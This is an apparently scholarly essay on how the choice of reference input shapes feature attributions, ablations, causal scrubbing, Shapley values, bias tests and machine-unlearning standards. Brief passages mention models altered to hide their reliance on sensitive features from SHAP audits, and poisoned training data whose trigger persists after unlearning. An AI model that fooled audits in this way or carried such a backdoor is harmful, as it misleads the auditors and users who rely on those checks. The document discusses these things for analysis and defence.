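$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

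In practice, a computer draws a training example $x'$, picks a random point on the path from it to the actual input, and calculates the gradient there. It repeats this many times and takes the average. By completeness, the averaged credits sum to

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\left[f(x')\right],$$

the gap between this output and the model's average output.

For the earlier function $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(2, 3)$, the baseline $(0, 0)$ gave credits of 3 and 3, and the baseline $(2, 0)$ gave 0 and 6. If $D$ contains these baselines in equal parts, expected gradients gives 1.5 and 4.5. The result still depends on the baselines, but now through their proportions in $D$.

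Averaging over references drawn from the training photographs removes most of the blind spot for black pixels, because a black pixel on a killer whale differs from the pixel at the same position in most of those photographs.

Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmarks that used artificial data with correlated features, though mostly by small margins, such as 3.73 against 3.67. The benchmarks hid features by replacing them with average, resampled or imputed values, which favours a method that relies on the same kind of reference. Results on photographs were less clear. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports that baselines from the training data did well when the experimenters removed the highest-ranked pixels, but so did random noise. When they removed a block around the centre of the attributions, all the baselines did about equally well.

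The method also only partly achieves the aim of staying close to ordinary data. The baselines are real photographs, but the gradients are computed on blends of two photographs, which the model never saw in training.

The choice of distribution can matter as much as the choice of baseline, as an example from particle physics shows. Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, trained a network to distinguish simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark from "background" collisions, which involve only known physics. An all-zero baseline makes little sense here because an angle of zero is a specific direction and some measured quantities can never be zero. They averaged over 200 background collisions, 20 from each of ten processes, so that the credits would show what separates the heavy quark from the background.

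To compare the rankings, Bardhan and colleagues retrained the network on only the highest-ranked features. The rankings from background collisions gave better accuracy than the ranking from zeros until the network had about 15 features. But the weighting of the ten processes also affected the ranking, even though both weightings used ordinary data. With equal weights, the masses of certain particle jets ranked among the top five features, although they barely distinguish the quark from the background. When they weighted each process by how often it occurs in the collider, to match the mixture that physicists observe, the jet masses ranked much lower.

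In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared six kinds of reference on five tabular datasets, using four attribution methods. They replaced the highest-ranked features with noise and measured how far the classifier's performance fell, reasoning that a good ranking should cause a steep fall. No reference was best in every case. Uniform noise and the values farthest from the actual input often did no better than a random control, while averages over training data generally did well. Haug and colleagues suggested that a reference works better the more closely it follows the data.

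Constant references also did well, but this is weaker evidence against that suggestion than it seems. The experimenters had rescaled every continuous feature to have a mean of zero, so the usual constant, a row of zeros, described an average case.

### Mean and resample ablation

Inside a network, there are two common ways to use ordinary data. Let $a(x)$ be a component's activation on the prompt $x$, and let $D$ be a set of reference prompts. *Mean ablation* replaces the activation with its average over $D$. *Resample ablation* replaces it with the activation from a prompt drawn at random from $D$:

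$$\tilde a_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\left[a(x')\right], \qquad \tilde a_{\text{resample}} = a(x'), \quad x' \sim D.$$

Miller and colleagues point out that both methods delete only the information in the component's contribution that varies across the reference distribution and keep the information that is constant.

Suppose a component produces two numbers on indirect-object prompts. The first is always 5 and signals that a name comes next. The second is 1 or −1, depending on which of the two names is correct. Mean ablation over these prompts gives $(5, 0)$, and resample ablation gives $(5, 1)$ or $(5, -1)$ at random. Both methods disrupt the choice between the names but preserve the signal that a name comes next. Zero ablation gives $(0, 0)$, which removes that signal too.

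If the reference prompts come from ordinary web text, where the next word is usually not a name, the first number varies across them, so mean and resample ablation disrupt that signal as well. The component and the prompts under study are the same as before, but the measured effect now includes recognising that a name should come next. The reference distribution therefore defines the task the researcher is explaining. With indirect-object prompts as the reference, the task is to choose between names, and with web text it is to predict the next word.

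Miller and colleagues showed how the choice of ablation can mislead researchers. They used a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a compiler generated its weights from a program. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection, but resample ablation replaces it with identical information, so the circuit can leave the connection out.

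Earlier researchers had included the connection in the correct circuit. They tested three automatic methods, but two searched with resample ablation and the third approximated it, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues also used resample ablation to define the correct circuit, and had all three methods score individual connections, every method recovered the circuit perfectly.

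Mean ablation can insert a value that never occurs on any prompt, such as $(5, 0)$ in the two-number example. Resample ablation always inserts a value that does occur, but that value carries information about a different prompt, which can cause spoofing.

### Causal scrubbing

Resampling has a good defence against the charge of spoofing when a researcher wants to test whether a component is irrelevant. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., Redwood Research, 2022) starts from what this claim means. It usually means that the component's activation carries no relevant information about the particular input, and rarely that any number would do in its place, since a huge value would wreck almost any network. Resampling tests the claim by replacing the activation with one from another prompt, which keeps its usual distribution but cuts its connection to the input. If the information is irrelevant, the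 replacement should do no harm. Spoofing is more of a problem when the researcher knows that a component matters and wants to measure how much.

Causal scrubbing extends resampling from single components to an explanation of a whole behaviour. The researcher first writes down what each important component is supposed to compute. In Redwood Research's example, the input contains three numbers. Component A is supposed to check whether the first number is greater than 3, B whether the second is, and D combines their outputs to check whether at least one of the two is. Component C is supposed to be irrelevant.

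This explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable. A should give the same answer for the inputs $(5, 6, 7)$ and $(8, 0, 4)$, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, so its activation on one input can replace its activation on the other. B's activations on these two inputs are not interchangeable, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input.

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes every kind of swap that the explanation allows, choosing replacements at random from the dataset. If the explanation is right, the network's average performance should not change. Each component thus has its own reference distribution, made up of inputs for which it is supposed to compute the same thing.

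Redwood Research tested an explanation of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The full explanation preserved 72% of the network's performance, on a scale where shuffling the correct answers gives 0%. Two less detailed versions preserved 84% and 88%. Redwood also studied induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it saw earlier in the text. A simple explanation of these heads preserved only 35% of performance, and a more complicated one preserved 86%.

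In a later comment on the article, Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, called the measure by far the most reasonable one available and wrote that its negative results had led the team to abandon interpretability research. Another researcher replied that the method had worked reasonably well on very small models, and that an existing explanation of how one of them does modular arithmetic had held up.

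A good score can also be misleading. If an explanation omits a component that normally suppresses the behaviour, it may overstate how well the remaining components account for that behaviour. If two features always agree in the dataset, causal scrubbing cannot show which one a component detects, because both explanations allow the same swaps.

### Marginal and conditional sampling

People who favour ordinary data disagree more deeply about how to handle correlated features. Suppose an analyst keeps a loan applicant's age, 19, and replaces their years of employment. *Marginal* sampling draws the replacement from all applicants and may produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *Conditional* sampling draws it only from 19-year-old applicants. In the earlier notation, the replacement distribution $q$ is $p(x_{\bar S})$ in the first case and $p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$ in the second.

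The debate has centred on *Shapley values*, a way of dividing credit that also comes from economics. To calculate them, an analyst reveals the features one at a time, records how each changes the model's average output, and averages these changes over every possible order. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the analyst keeps the features in $S$ and samples the rest. With two features, the first receives

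$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\right],$$

and the second receives the same with the labels exchanged.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example in which one feature is an exact copy of another. In a version with slightly different numbers, $x_1$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The model is $f = x_1$, so it does not use $x_2$. In the case to be explained, both features equal 1.

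| Features kept | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only in the third row. Marginal sampling draws $x_1$ without regard to $x_2$, so its average is 0. Under conditional sampling, knowing that $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$. The marginal credits are therefore

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0,$$

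and the conditional credits are

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac12.$$

When the correlation is weaker, conditional sampling gives less credit to $x_2$. If the average of $x_1$ when $x_2 = 1$ were 0.6, the conditional credits would be 0.7 for $x_1$ and 0.3 for $x_2$. When the features are independent, the two methods agree.

Janzing and colleagues consider it a mistake to give credit to a feature that the model never reads. Their argument rests on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Observing that $x_2 = 1$ is evidence about $x_1$, but typing a 1 into the model's second input does not change the first. The model's inputs cause its output, so they hold that an explanation should describe what happens when someone sets some inputs and leaves the others to vary as usual:

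$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right].$$

Here $Y$ is the model's output, and the right-hand side is the marginal average. We don't need to know how the features affect one another in the outside world, because the intervention takes place inside the computer. The theory behind SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, called for conditional sampling and treated marginal sampling as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal sampling is the right method.

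Their experiments add less support than the argument does. Marginal sampling came closer to the true credits of linear models, but they defined a feature's true credit as its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the mean, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value for a linear model.

Supporters of conditional sampling object that marginal sampling tests the model on impossible inputs. In the example, half of the marginal samples for the third row combine $x_2 = 1$ with $x_1 = -1$, which never happens. A second model, $g = x_2$, gives the same output as $f$ on every input that can occur, but marginal sampling gives its features credits of 0 and 1, the reverse of those for $f$. Conditional sampling gives each feature a credit of a half in both models. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that conditional sampling always gives equal attributions to models that agree on all realistic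 inputs, whereas marginal sampling is guaranteed to do so only for models that agree on every input, including impossible ones.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan, for example, wants to know about the bank's particular model. Chen and colleagues trained a model on data from a lending website, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and set up to ten features to their averages in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell far more when they followed the marginal ranking than the conditional one. This result is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because a feature's marginal value is the amount by which the model's score changes when that feature moves to its average.

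A biologist may care more about which genes affect a disease than about which genes one model happens to use. Chen and colleagues tested this case by taking real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulating a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they shared credit within each group. But marginal values worked about as well with a model that spread its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

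Estimating the conditional distribution also introduces error, especially with many features. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent versions of widely used Shapley software default to marginal sampling. The paper describes conditional sampling as the right choice for identifying which features carry information about a prediction, but notes that existing packages do not provide reliable confidence intervals for the conditional results.

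Like Haug's earlier comparison, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) found that no reference was best overall. It tested eight versions of Shapley values on five datasets about financial, health and other risks. The versions included fixed references as well as marginal and conditional sampling. References that gave more selective explanations also tended to give explanations that were less stable under small changes to the input. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts, no version made reviewers more accurate than they were without an explanation, though the explanations did make them more confident.

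### Auditing for a protected attribute

The choice of sampling can change the result when an auditor checks a model for discrimination. Suppose $x_1$ records which of two districts an applicant lives in, and $x_2$ is a protected attribute, such as ethnicity. If the city is completely segregated, each feature is a copy of the other. When a bank's model uses only the district, marginal sampling gives ethnicity no credit, while conditional sampling gives it half.

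*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that high Shapley values for protected attributes can raise legal and ethical concerns. The conditional result could therefore get the bank into trouble over ethnicity, even though its model never reads that attribute and changing it on an application would not alter the decision. The correlation might also have a legitimate explanation. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of a model whose predictions differ by gender because gender is correlated with education, which is relevant to the task.

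But the marginal result does not show that the bank treats the two groups equally, since its model gives every member of one group a score of 1 and every member of the other −1. A bank that used ethnicity directly could switch to the district, and the marginal credit for ethnicity would fall from 1 to 0 without changing any decisions. Lin and colleagues also cite work that altered models to hide their reliance on sensitive features from SHAP. Such a model can discriminate against real applicants while following a harmless rule on the unrealistic ones that marginal sampling creates, but conditional sampling can expose it.

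Defenders of marginal sampling can reply that an auditor should look for proxies directly, for instance by comparing the two groups' scores. Chen and colleagues see conditional values as a way to detect hidden dependence on an excluded attribute, but acknowledge that ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies. An auditor also cannot tell from conditional credits whether a bank's model reads ethnicity or district, and needs to know which before recommending a change to the model.

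*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a compromise that accounts for how the features affect one another in the world. If ethnicity influences where people live, setting $x_2$ also changes $x_1$, and each feature receives half the credit. If a third factor determines both, setting one does not change the other, and the credits are 1 and 0, as under marginal sampling. To use this method, the auditor has to know what causes segregation, which may be harder to establish than anything about the model.

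The credits also depend on who is in the reference set. If it contains only members of the applicant's own group, both features always equal 1, the average output is already 1, and every credit is zero under either kind of sampling. As with mean ablation, the explanation omits anything that is constant across the reference distribution.

An auditor can avoid relying on the protected attribute's own credit. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), which also forms part of Ferrara's thesis, proposes training a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from the Shapley values of the model's features. If this classifier does better than chance, the model is treating the groups differently. According to Ferrara, this can reveal differences even when average outcomes are equal, for example because a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. In the segregated city,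 the test succeeds with both kinds of sampling because the district's credit identifies the group. The credit is 1 for one group and −1 for the other under marginal sampling, and ½ and −½ under conditional sampling.

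## The case for a matched contrast

People who ask why something happened usually have an unstated alternative in mind. Someone who asks why a language model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" may want to know why it chose Paris rather than Rome, or why it named a city rather than a country. The first question calls for a comparison with "The Colosseum is in", and the second for a comparison with "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". On this view, the words "Eiffel Tower" have a separate effect for each alternative, rather than a single effect that an empty or average reference could measure. The reference should therefore match the actual case in everything except what the question is about.

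Of all the views, this is the closest to Mill's method of difference, which compares cases that differ in only one respect. A black image or a randomly chosen photograph differs from the original photograph in almost every pixel, so a change in output could have many causes. Clinical trials avoid this problem by comparing patients who take a drug with similar patients who take a placebo. Supporters of matched contrasts can answer the complaint that replacing "Paris" with "Rome" gives a result that depends on both words by pointing out that the question was also about both words.

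### Counterfactual ablation

Inside a network, the matched contrast takes the form of *counterfactual ablation*. The experimenter writes a second prompt for each prompt $x$, runs the model on it, and uses the resulting activation as the replacement:

$$\tilde a = a(\pi(x)).$$

Here $\pi$ is the rule that turns a prompt into its partner. Li and Janson describe the partner as a neutral prompt that preserves most aspects of the original but lacks the task-relevant information. Resample ablation instead draws the second prompt independently of the original.

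One standard task uses prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", which the model should complete with a number above 12. To make the matched prompt, researchers change the starting year to 1801, so that almost any two digits make sense. This changes only the lower limit, while the grammar, the century and the need for a number stay the same.

Li and Janson think the close match is the main reason for the method's popularity. The two prompts share most of their words, so the replacement is unlikely to contradict what the rest of the network has computed. Such a contradiction is one way spoofing can occur. *MIB* cites the related advantage that the replacement, unlike a constant or added noise, is always a value the component would take on some input.

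The more closely the reference input matches the original, the more of the model's computation the experiment leaves untested. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden reveals components that distinguish the two people, but not those that recognise a political leader or establish that the answer is a country. That is the right result for explaining why the model answered "Germany" rather than "the United States", but the components it finds are not all the model needs to answer.

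Even two well-matched contrasts can point to different components. In the indirect-object task, three attention heads called name movers copy the right name into the answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second mention of the repeated name with the other name, patching missed most of these heads. When they replaced the two names in the opening clause with random ones, almost every version of patching found all three. They attribute the difference to the first contrast tracing which name or position is the right one, while the second traces the names themselves.

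### From noise to swapped names

Matched prompts were not always the usual choice. An influential study of factual recall instead corrupted the subject of each prompt with noise, a technique that Li and Janson later modified. The study suggested that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts in its early-middle feed-forward layers while processing the subject's last token.

In 2023 Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with both kinds of corruption, noise and swapped subjects. For the swaps, they built 145 pairs of prompts about similar subjects, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, with the same number of tokens in both prompts of a pair. They restored five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was hardly visible with swapped subjects. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

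They found that swaps gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J. They did not conclude that the noise results were false, but they found signs that noise disrupts the model more than intended. On ordinary indirect-object prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. After a swap, the pattern was the same, with the two names' roles exchanged. After noise, 26% of their attention went to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide the name movers brought back the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half after noise.

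Both results could also be right, because the two experiments may have measured different things. Noise obscures everything about the Eiffel Tower, including the fact that it is a landmark, whereas a swap changes only which landmark it is. Layers that help recognise landmarks in general could therefore restore much of the answer after noise but almost none of it after a swap.

Zhang and Nanda recommended swaps wherever possible, and this is now common practice. *MIB* supplies a fixed partner for every prompt, and the competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) used these pairs to score all its entries. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library with 13 methods for finding circuits, 11 of which need paired prompts.

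Researchers design the pairs separately for each task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* pairs each arithmetic problem with another in the same format. It pairs each logical expression with a copy in which one edit, such as changing "or" to "and", reverses the truth value. For multiple-choice questions, the copy has the same answers in a different order, so that the correct letter changes. Reordering the answers doesn't change the question or the knowledge needed to answer it, so the resulting circuit probably shows how the model turns an answer into a letter more than how it works out the answer.

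The competition's results seem to favour counterfactual ablation, but they are hard to interpret because the scoring also used counterfactual ablation, which gives an advantage to circuits found in the same way. Arad and colleagues report scores for a single circuit-finding method run with three kinds of replacement. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the average distance between the circuits' behaviour and the full model's was 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimal constants. The benchmark also includes one model that its designers trained to contain a known circuit, so the method's results can be checked against that circuit. On a scale where 1 means ranking every true connection above all the others, averages scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and counterfactual values 0.73. These differences are small and come from a single model, but they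 do not support the large advantage seen on GPT-2.

### A healthy version of the same patient

Integrated gradients can also use a matched contrast. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to medical images, where integrated gradients with a black baseline can miss the signs of disease. For instance, oesophageal manometry records pressure along the gullet as an image. In some patients, the sign of disease is the absence of normal pressure waves, which leaves low values in the image. A baseline of zeros also has low values there, so the most important region gets little credit.

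They instead propose a healthy version of the same patient's scan. They require a baseline to have a near-neutral disease score, be plausible as a real scan, and stay close to the original. A black image fails the second and third conditions. A healthy scan from another patient fails the third because its anatomy also differs.

Geiger and colleagues first consider an ideal case. Let $f$ be the classifier's score for the disease. A *perfect counterfactual baseline* $x^*$ has three properties:

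1. Its score $f(x^*)$ is neutral.
2. It is identical to the scan $x$ outside some minimal set $S$ of pixels, the pathological ones.
3. The difference $f(x) - f(x^*)$ depends only on the pixels in $S$.

They prove that only the pathological pixels then receive credit:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = 0 \ \text{ for } i \notin S, \qquad \sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x^*).$$

This follows from completeness. Pixels outside $S$ match the baseline, so they receive no credit, just like the black parts of the killer whale. The credits inside $S$ must therefore add up to the whole difference in score.

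The result is correct but close to circular. Integrated gradients gives no credit to a pixel that matches the baseline, even if the model relies on that pixel. If the two scans are defined to differ only where the disease is, the method can assign credit only there.

A counterfactual baseline can hide a feature the model relies on if the input and the baseline share it. Suppose a classifier's score is $f = x_1 + 3x_2 - 3$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the scan shows a lesion and $x_2$ is 1 if it carries the printed marker of a particular hospital. A scan with both scores 1. The healthy version has no lesion but keeps the marker, so it scores exactly 0 and is a perfect counterfactual baseline. Against this baseline, the lesion receives a credit of 1 and the marker receives none, even though erasing the marker would lower the score by 3 and removing the lesion would lower it by only 1. The attribution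 is right for a doctor who wants to know what separates this scan from a healthy one, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the classifier relies on hospital markers.

Real healthy versions are imperfect, so Geiger and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. For any baseline $b$,

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x; b) - \mathrm{IG}(x; x^*)\| \le \left(\tfrac{L}{2}\|x - x^*\| + G\right)\|b - x^*\|.$$

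$L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change between nearby inputs, and $G$ is the largest gradient along the paths. The bound has two terms because changing the baseline changes both the path, and so the gradients along it, and the factor $x_i - b_i$. A baseline close to the perfect one therefore can't give very different credits. But the derivation doesn't depend on $x^*$ being healthy. The same inequality holds if a black image replaces it, so the bound shows that attributions are stable near any baseline and gives no reason to prefer $x^*$. It also limits only the worst case, so a more distant baseline could have a smaller error.

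Experiments provide independent evidence for using a matched contrast. In one, Geiger and colleagues implanted a tumour-like object into half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect it, so they had an exact healthy version of every altered scan. Attributions matched the implant best when the baseline was that exact version, less well when it was a generated approximation, and worst when it was all zeros.

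For real patients, they generated the healthy versions in two ways. One used a variational autoencoder, which compresses the scan into a short code and adjusts the code until the classifier's output moves towards "healthy". The other used a diffusion model, which adds noise to the scan and then removes it while instructed to produce a healthy image, without using the classifier. The table gives the share of attribution that fell outside the region annotated as diseased, so lower is better.

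| Baseline or map | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred copy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 healthy scans from other patients | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Healthy version, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Plain difference from the autoencoder's version | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

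Healthy scans from other patients did little better than ordinary training images, so the benefit seems to come from the match. Marking the changed pixels (last row) did much worse than using the healthy version as a baseline. The generators alter many pixels that hardly affect the classifier, and the gradients give these little weight. Even so, most of the attribution fell outside the annotated region in every case.

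This measure rewards agreement with medical annotators, who marked where the disease is, not what the classifier uses. Geiger and colleagues took an attribution map, deleted everything outside the annotated region, and then replaced the scan's pixels in order of importance to see how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. If the classifier used only the diseased region, this map should have done very well, but it did not on any of the three datasets. They suggest that either the classifier uses information elsewhere in the scan or the altered images disrupt its predictions. If the first explanation is right, a baseline that moves attribution into the annotated region could score better while giving a less accurate account of the classifier.

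An earlier test needs no annotators. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021), Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues trained a generator to turn an image of one class into a similar image of another, which served as the reference. They then copied the highest-ranked pixels from the real image into the generated one and measured how far the classifier's output moved back to the original class. Attributions based on the matched pair outperformed conventional ones on three datasets, including biological images that human experts cannot classify. The test applies directly to the classifier, but, like the baseline, it misses the hospital marker if both images contain it, because copying it across changes nothing.

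### Harmless edits as a control

Researchers use matched pairs of prompts to test language models for bias. They change a patient's gender, leave the rest of the text alone, and count how often the model's answer changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that this count means little by itself, because any edit that changes the gender also changes the wording, for example by replacing the pronouns or adding "patient gender: female". Language models often change their answers after a harmless rewording, so the wording may be responsible for the changed answers.

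Their first example uses 919 medical exam questions about diagnosis, chosen so that the patient's gender should not matter. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers from a model with 8 billion parameters. Paraphrasing part of the question changed 14.1%, a difference well within the range of chance. A model with 70 billion parameters changed its answers less often overall, but slightly more often after gender swaps (7.4%) than after paraphrases (6.0%).

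The proposed remedy is to compare two differences. Let $p$ be the original prompt, $p'$ the version with the gender changed, and $p''$ a paraphrase. If $d$ measures how far the model's answer probabilities move, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = d(p, p') - d(p, p'').$$

Gender has an effect of its own only if $\Delta$ is reliably above zero on average. The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit, because larger rewordings change more answers. On one question about whether a patient could manage at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens altered by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each prompt up to 50 times, until the paraphrase changed about the same share of tokens as the edit under study. For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point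 of the target.

Several earlier conclusions did not hold up under this comparison. MedPerturb, a study of medical triage, had reported that models respond to a patient's gender and writing style. Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests on its 100 cases and found only five significant effects, none from gender and all from colourful language in the smaller of two models. Q-Pain had found racial differences in GPT-2 Large's recommendations for pain treatment. A replication found five significant differences between groups, but for four of them a paraphrase also had a significant effect. On DiscrimEval, a test of discrimination in decisions such as lending, none of 14 demographic contrasts had an effect distinguishable from that of paraphrasing, although some raw effects were large. This result does not contradict the original study, which tested a different model.

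One expected bias did remain. When two Qwen models were given short biographies of professors and nurses, changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of the answer "professor" by about 0.5. This shift was too small to change many answers. In the larger model, gender swaps changed the answer only about 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. But the shift was consistent in direction, and regression detected it easily.

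The negative results also show less where the tests ignored the direction of change. Suppose a gender swap and a paraphrase each change the advice for 14 of 100 patients. If the paraphrase makes seven answers more cautious and seven less cautious, while the swap makes all 14 less cautious, the counts are equal but only the swap has disadvantaged a group. The MedPerturb tests measured how much answers changed but not in which direction, so they could miss a small, consistent bias. Yang and colleagues did test for direction in the pain-treatment data and found no racial effect that exceeded the matched paraphrase. They caution that the medical datasets are small and that some paraphrases may alter the meaning, which would make a real effect harder to detect. Their negative results therefore mean that the effect of gender is indistinguishable from that of rewording, but advice that changes with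 a patient's gender still depends on an irrelevant detail.

Activation patching can use similar controls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends patching unrelated activations as well, to check that the effect is specific to the component under study.

### The costs of matching

Good pairs are hard to make, which Seth and colleagues say has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. Many methods subtract one prompt's activations from the other's at each position, so both prompts need the same number of tokens. By default, the library discards pairs that don't align. It can also generate partner prompts automatically, for instance by swapping one named person for another or reversing who did what to whom. Such edits suit questions with short answers that depend on a particular word. The library offers no circuit discovery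 for its instruction-following task because that behaviour has no natural partner prompt.

A matched contrast works best when the researcher already has a good idea of which property matters, and this makes open-ended behaviour especially difficult to study. To learn why a model flatters a user over a long conversation, a researcher would need a second conversation that differs only in whatever causes the flattery, but that cause is what the researcher is trying to find.

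The contrast is also the researcher's choice. Li and Janson describe constructing pairs as a subjective process that has to start over for each task. Heimersheim and Nanda advise trying a range of corrupted prompts, because each gives different information. *MIB* instead fixes the pairs, on the grounds that the counterfactual largely defines the task. This makes results from different laboratories comparable, but those results may all share the limitations of one contrast.

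Finally, a replacement that depends on the input can leak information about it, which is why Li and Janson do not count counterfactual ablation as total. Some of this leakage is intentional, since the partner prompt should preserve whatever the experiment is not about. It is more of a problem when the partner always reverses the answer. Suppose a component outputs 1 when the first of two names is correct and −1 when the second is. Swapping the names' roles flips the sign, so the correct name can still be inferred from the replacement. The ablation has removed no information, and the model gets the answer wrong only because later layers process the reversed signal as usual, which makes the damage a case of spoofing. Replacing the names with random ones prevents this leak, but as *MIB* points out, it also changes the task from producing the correct name to preferring it to a random one.

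## Unlearning: must the model match one that never saw the data?

The retain-only model is the closest thing to a matched contrast for training data, because it is trained in the same way as the original model but without the forget set. If a person wants their records deleted, it seems that the company should end up with the model it would have had without them. Under this *retraining standard*, unlearning succeeds when nobody can distinguish the resulting model from a retain-only model.

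Other work uses unlearning to control what a model can supply, for example to stop it from helping people build weapons. On this *outcome standard*, unlearning succeeds when the model can no longer supply the knowledge, whatever a retrained model would do. WMDP, a benchmark of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber security, scores methods by how far they lower the model's accuracy. Yoon and colleagues point out that the goal of preventing a model from supplying such knowledge does not correspond to deleting any defined part of the training data.

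### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose a model scores 80% on a set of four-option questions about dangerous chemistry, and its developer wants to remove the influence of some specialist papers. A retain-only model would still score 45%, because the ordinary textbooks left in its training data cover some of the questions. Guessing would score 25%.

| Behaviour after unlearning | Outcome standard | Retraining standard |
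|---|---|---|
| Refuses every question | Pass | Fail |
| Answers at chance, 25% | Pass | Fail |
| Gives the retain-only model's answers, 45% | Fail | Pass |

A real retain-only model can have even more knowledge than this. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Across the five model-benchmark combinations in their main study, the original models answered 95–100% of the forget questions correctly, and the retain-only models answered 77–82% correctly. Under the retraining standard, successful unlearning should therefore lower accuracy by only about 20 percentage points.

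Khan and colleagues applied six unlearning methods at three learning rates, which control how strongly each update changes the model. They measured each unlearned model's distance from the retain-only model by adding the difference in accuracy on the forget questions to the difference on the retained ones. At the lowest learning rate, the methods that forgot most also tended to come closest to the retain-only model. At the highest, for one model on one benchmark, ranking the methods by how much they forgot gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by closeness. Training on deliberately wrong answers gave the lowest accuracy on the forget questions but left the model farthest from the retain-only model, because it also ruined the model's other answers.

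### A dispute over a word

In their 2026 position paper, Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the retraining standard and call other goals by names such as refusal, suppression or editing. They object that the term now covers different guarantees and that benchmarks mix them. MUSE, for example, compares an unlearned model with a retrained one when it measures privacy leakage, but when it measures memorised text and facts, it treats less overlap with the original answers as better.

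The distinction matters most when training data have taught a model a skill. Suppose a company trains a model on a rival's worked mathematical solutions without permission and must then unlearn them. It could train the model to refuse those problems and keep the improvement in mathematics. The outcome standard, applied to the problems in the forget set, would count this as a success. The retraining standard would not, unless a retain-only model was equally good at mathematics. Poisoned data raise the same issue, because an attacker plants them to change how the model behaves on other inputs. A model may still respond to the attacker's trigger even if it cannot reproduce the poisoned examples.

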